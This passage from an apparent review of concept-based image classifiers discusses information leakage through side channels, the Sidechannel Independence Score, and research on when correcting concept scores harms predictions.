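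The study seems to cover only eight models, which is far too few to tell 0.975 from 0.940. The models also fall into two groups. Trust averaged 0.79 for those with the attribute predictor and −0.03 for those with CLIP's scores. Any measure that separates the two groups would correlate strongly with trust.

The study measures trust as the average rating across all predictions, right or wrong. A model with convincing lists for its wrong predictions would score well, so the rating reflects how plausible the explanations are. Comparing the ratings for correct and incorrect predictions would show whether the explanations helped people notice mistakes.

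### Predictions that bypass the concepts

Some models have a side channel for extra information, so that information doesn't have to be hidden in the concept scores. The side channel is a set of unnamed numbers that goes from the image to the final step alongside the concepts. It usually restores the accuracy lost by restricting the model to concepts, but it is then unclear how much of a prediction the concepts account for.

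*ELUDE* (2022) addressed this question earlier, for classifiers that were already trained. It explains as much of the classifier's output as it can with a linear combination of attributes, then looks for a small set of unnamed features that account for the rest. This makes the unexplained part visible, but may overstate how much the attributes explain. For example, if a classifier recognises horses by grass, and nearly all the animals on grass have hooves, "has hooves" can predict much of the classifier's output without having influenced it.

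Debot and Marra test whether the side channel influences predictions by replacing its input with values that don't depend on the photograph. The share of predictions that stay the same is the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the SIS is 60%. Debot and Marra report a 95% margin of two percentage points for this example, but the bound they use gives about 4.3.

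They tested five kinds of model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and on MNIST-Addition, where the class is the sum of two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on MNIST-Addition, where the digits are the concepts and completely determine the class.

Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is off. On MNIST-Addition, models with a flexible final step learned to do without the side channel and stayed highly accurate, with no measurable loss. Models that were linear in the concepts were accurate only when they depended on the side channel instead of the concepts.

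On CelebA, the concepts don't fully determine the class, so some loss of accuracy is expected. For the class "young", a linear model reached 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed numbers until the penalty shifted them to concepts such as grey hair. The first model's heavy use of unnamed numbers therefore added only 0.2 points. So how much a model relies on unnamed information can greatly overstate how much accuracy it would lose without it.

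SIS does not test whether the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. The four-bird model has an SIS of 100% because it has no side channel, even though its beak score encodes the species. SIS and CTL detect different ways a model can bypass the concepts, so a model would need to do well on both before its accuracy could count as the accuracy of an explained classifier.

### The defence of leakage

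*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. It assumes that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. It also assumes, citing user studies, that most users would not accept a large loss of accuracy, even in exchange for better explanations. If both are true, a useful model needs some way to use information that the concepts lack.

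He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part of the model holds all the information about the class that the concepts leave out. Localisation means that the model's information about a concept stays in the part that changes when a person corrects that concept. The beak score violates localisation because correcting it erases the species code. A model that kept the species information in separate numbers would avoid this problem.

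To encourage benign leakage, he added a training term that penalises wrong predictions made after every concept is set to its true value. He tested this on CUB, using only 22 of the 112 concepts in the cleaned version. A strict model used only those 22 concepts, and a hybrid model also used 500 unnamed numbers.

| Model | Class accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 47.6% | 93.9% |
| Hybrid with the added training term | 73.3% | 93.7% |

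The hybrid model is almost 26 points more accurate than the strict one and detects the concepts equally well. Its accuracy also rises when people correct its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.45. Without the added term, the hybrid model shared only 2.0 with the strict one.

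He concludes that the measures researchers normally use don't show the leaky model to be less interpretable. That is a fair criticism of those measures, but the evidence about the weights is weaker than it looks. Five weights of 1.0 add up to 5, while 500 weights of 0.02 add up to 10, so the unnamed numbers could decide a prediction without any of them reaching the top five. The accuracies suggest that this happens often, because the hybrid model was right and the strict model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. The hybrid model's SIS would show how many of its predictions need the unnamed numbers.

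Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model's explanations are partial, but argues that a strict model with missing concepts is no better, because it can't fully explain its predictions either. This conflates explaining why a bird is a cardinal with explaining why the model predicted "cardinal". The strict model's 22 concepts don't fully explain why the bird is a cardinal, but if its concept scores don't leak, they do fully explain the model's prediction, even when it is wrong. The hybrid model's list doesn't fully explain either the bird's class or the prediction.

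A user who accepts benign leakage therefore gives up the ability to check a whole prediction. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. With benign leakage, correcting the grade could still work as the doctor expects, but the doctor wouldn't learn that the model had inferred that the cancer had spread, or from what. The source tag in the horse photographs could also influence a prediction without appearing among the reasons. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern but leaves them outside his argument, as a problem of neural networks in general.

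This trade-off may still suit some users. A birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species, and likes to see a few reasons, gains a lot from 26 points of accuracy. But someone who has to justify or contest a decision needs to know what influenced it besides the reasons shown.

### When a correct correction does harm

The defence depends heavily on corrections, since they are the main evidence that a leaky model uses its concepts. In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. They proved that replacing a wrong concept score with the true one can increase the model's error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

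Correcting a score can make the prediction worse because the final step learns from scores that contain the model's usual mistakes. Suppose reeds often hide a heron's beak, so the beak score is low, and the unnamed numbers record the reeds. The final step can learn that a low beak score together with reeds means "heron". If a user correctly changes the beak to "long", the final step receives a combination that was not in its training data, and its prediction may get worse.

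Espinosa Zarlenga's training term covers only the case in which a person has corrected every concept. With dozens or hundreds of concepts, people will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected each model's concepts in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average error at any point was higher than with no corrections.

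| Training | Class accuracy | Harmful orders of correction | Largest increase in error, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Espinosa Zarlenga's term | 78.2% | 91.2% | 0.0054 |
| With a further penalty for harmful steps | 78.1% | 51.4% | 0.0004 |

The further penalty applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the error. It made harmful orders much less common and the remaining harm much smaller, and it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Even without the penalty, the average harm over many photographs was small, but a correction could do much more damage to a single prediction. Models trained with neither term had an accuracy of 77.9%, so accuracy is again almost no help in identifying which model a person can safely correct.

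Harm was more common when the 50 concepts left more of the class unexplained, which is also when leakage is most necessary according to the defence. Even with both terms, about half of the orders included a point where true information had made the model worse. Verghese and colleagues drew these orders at random, and they leave to future work whether a user who starts with the most obvious mistakes would fare better or worse.
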